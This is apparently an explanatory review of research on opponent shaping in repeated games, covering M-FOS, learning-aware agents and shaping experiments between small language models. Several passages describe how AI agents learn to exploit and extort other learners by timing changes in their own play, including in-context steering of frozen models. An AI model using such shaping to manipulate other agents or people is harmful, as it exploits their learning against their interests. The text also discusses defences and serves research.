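An extortioner keeps one strategy and waits for its opponent to adapt. In opponent shaping, an agent instead changes its own play as the opponent learns, to influence what the opponent learns next. The usual target is a "naive" learner, which treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment and adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff.

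Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained such an agent, called M-FOS, with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. M-FOS learned to maximize its total payoff over a match, which lasted for 100 updates of the opponent's strategy. It averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting.

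A fixed extortioner can't push its opponent below that guarantee, but M-FOS could, because the learner was slow to adjust. M-FOS began with something like tit-for-tat, which taught the learner to cooperate. It then alternated between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. Each time, the learner moved toward the best response to a strategy that M-FOS was about to drop.

Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving M-FOS an opponent that saw its next strategy in advance and chose the best response. M-FOS could no longer exploit the delay and settled on something close to ordinary extortion, with an average of −0.71.

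M-FOS had advantages that a real adversary would lack. It had access to the opponent's exact strategy after every update, and the researchers calculated expected payoffs directly instead of having the agents play out each game. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested shaping with neural networks that had to learn from samples of play. An agent trained with the M-FOS method defected from the start and failed to shape its opponent. Agents trained with the paper's own method succeeded by encouraging naive learners to cooperate early on and exploiting them toward the end.

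Shaping doesn't always hurt the learner. Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two players harvest apples but have to clean a polluted river for the apples to grow. Their agents got naive learners to do most of the cleaning, but the learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods, because there were more apples to share.

### Shaping language models

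*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping on language models with the running example's payoffs. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B (2024), a very small open model. The naive copy saw only the last round and updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred, and it updated only after five games, so its training rewarded it for influencing the other copy's updates.

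| Pair | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The naive learner ended up cooperating almost all the time with a shaper that almost always defected. No fixed extortion strategy could achieve this outcome, since an extortioner's payoff in this game stays below 3.67. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

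The result held when the learner started by cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper needed to cooperate for longer with learners that were less cooperative at first. Showing an ordinary learner a summary of earlier rounds wasn't enough to make it a shaper, so the advantage didn't come just from having more information.

The same method can encourage cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper a reward of 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, the shaper taught the naive learner to cooperate and then cooperated too. The learner's average reward was 2.86, almost three times what two naive learners get when they play each other.

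This is the clearest experimental evidence that one language model can steer another through losses and rewards, but it comes from a single small model that could only answer with one of two moves. The attack also requires a target that keeps updating its parameters on games against the adversary. Most deployed models don't do that, although one that trained on records of its own interactions might.

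An agent may be vulnerable even if its parameters are fixed, as long as it adapts within a game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks against a wide variety of memory-one opponents. The networks learned to identify each opponent from the rounds so far and switch to the best response. The researchers then froze one network's parameters and trained a new network against it, which learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting the way it adapted.

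Language models also adapt to what is in their prompts. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) found that they responded within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategies. This could help a model notice an attack, but Weis and colleagues' result suggests that an adversary could use the same responsiveness to steer it. However, no one in these experiments extorted a large language model this way.

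### Guarantees for learning agents

A designer can choose a no-regret learning method, which guarantees that the agent's average regret per round shrinks toward zero, whatever its opponent does. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round, with the other player's moves unchanged.

In the running example, defecting always gives a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating against the same move. An agent's regret for not always defecting is therefore the number of times it cooperated. A no-regret learner has to stop cooperating almost entirely, so nobody can extort it, and its average payoff is at least about 1. But it can't sustain cooperation with a trustworthy partner, because its regret is calculated as if the partner's moves would have stayed the same had it defected. The loss budget described earlier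 guarantees the same long-run minimum and still allows cooperation.

No-regret learners can be vulnerable in other games. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that a strategic player can always do about as well against them as it would by announcing its strategy in advance and having the other player respond optimally. Against some common no-regret methods, it can do better than this in certain games. These methods favor whichever move has the best record so far, so an adversary can build up a good record for one move and then change its play. The learner keeps choosing that move until another has a better record.

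Deng and colleagues also proved that a stricter guarantee prevents this extra gain. The learner must have no regret about any particular move, meaning that it wouldn't have gained by replacing every use of that move with another. These theorems apply to very long games and don't show how much an adversary could gain in a short one.

### Training against shapers

An agent could also learn to resist shaping by training against agents that try to shape it. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS. The agents reached nearly full cooperation and played something close to tit-for-tat.

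Meulemans and colleagues explain how shapers, agents that try to influence what other agents learn, can come to cooperate. A shaper that faces naive learners has a reason to switch from constant defection to extortion, which gets a higher payoff. When two extortioners meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both gradually become cooperative. A group made up only of shapers remained in mutual defection, because without naive learners they never saw how their own behavior could change another agent's.

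*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* and the studies by Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues used fairly small learners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It found that ordinary reinforcement learning led several open models to defect in three games. It instead used a training method called Advantage Alignment to try to make models cooperative and hard to exploit.

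With this method, training favors moves that are bad for the opponent when the agent has done worse than it expected so far in the game, and moves that are good for the opponent when the agent has done better. An agent trained this way has a reason to retaliate after losses, like a WSLS player, but it also takes account of how its moves affect the other side.

Weis and colleagues found that training against varied opponents produced cooperation only if the agents had to work out whom they were facing. Half of each agent's games were against another learner and half against randomly chosen memory-one strategies. Agents that were told who their opponent was ended up in mutual defection. Identifying opponents in advance might protect an agent from a known adversary, but in training it removed the agents' reason to adapt during a game, and with it the pressure to cooperate.
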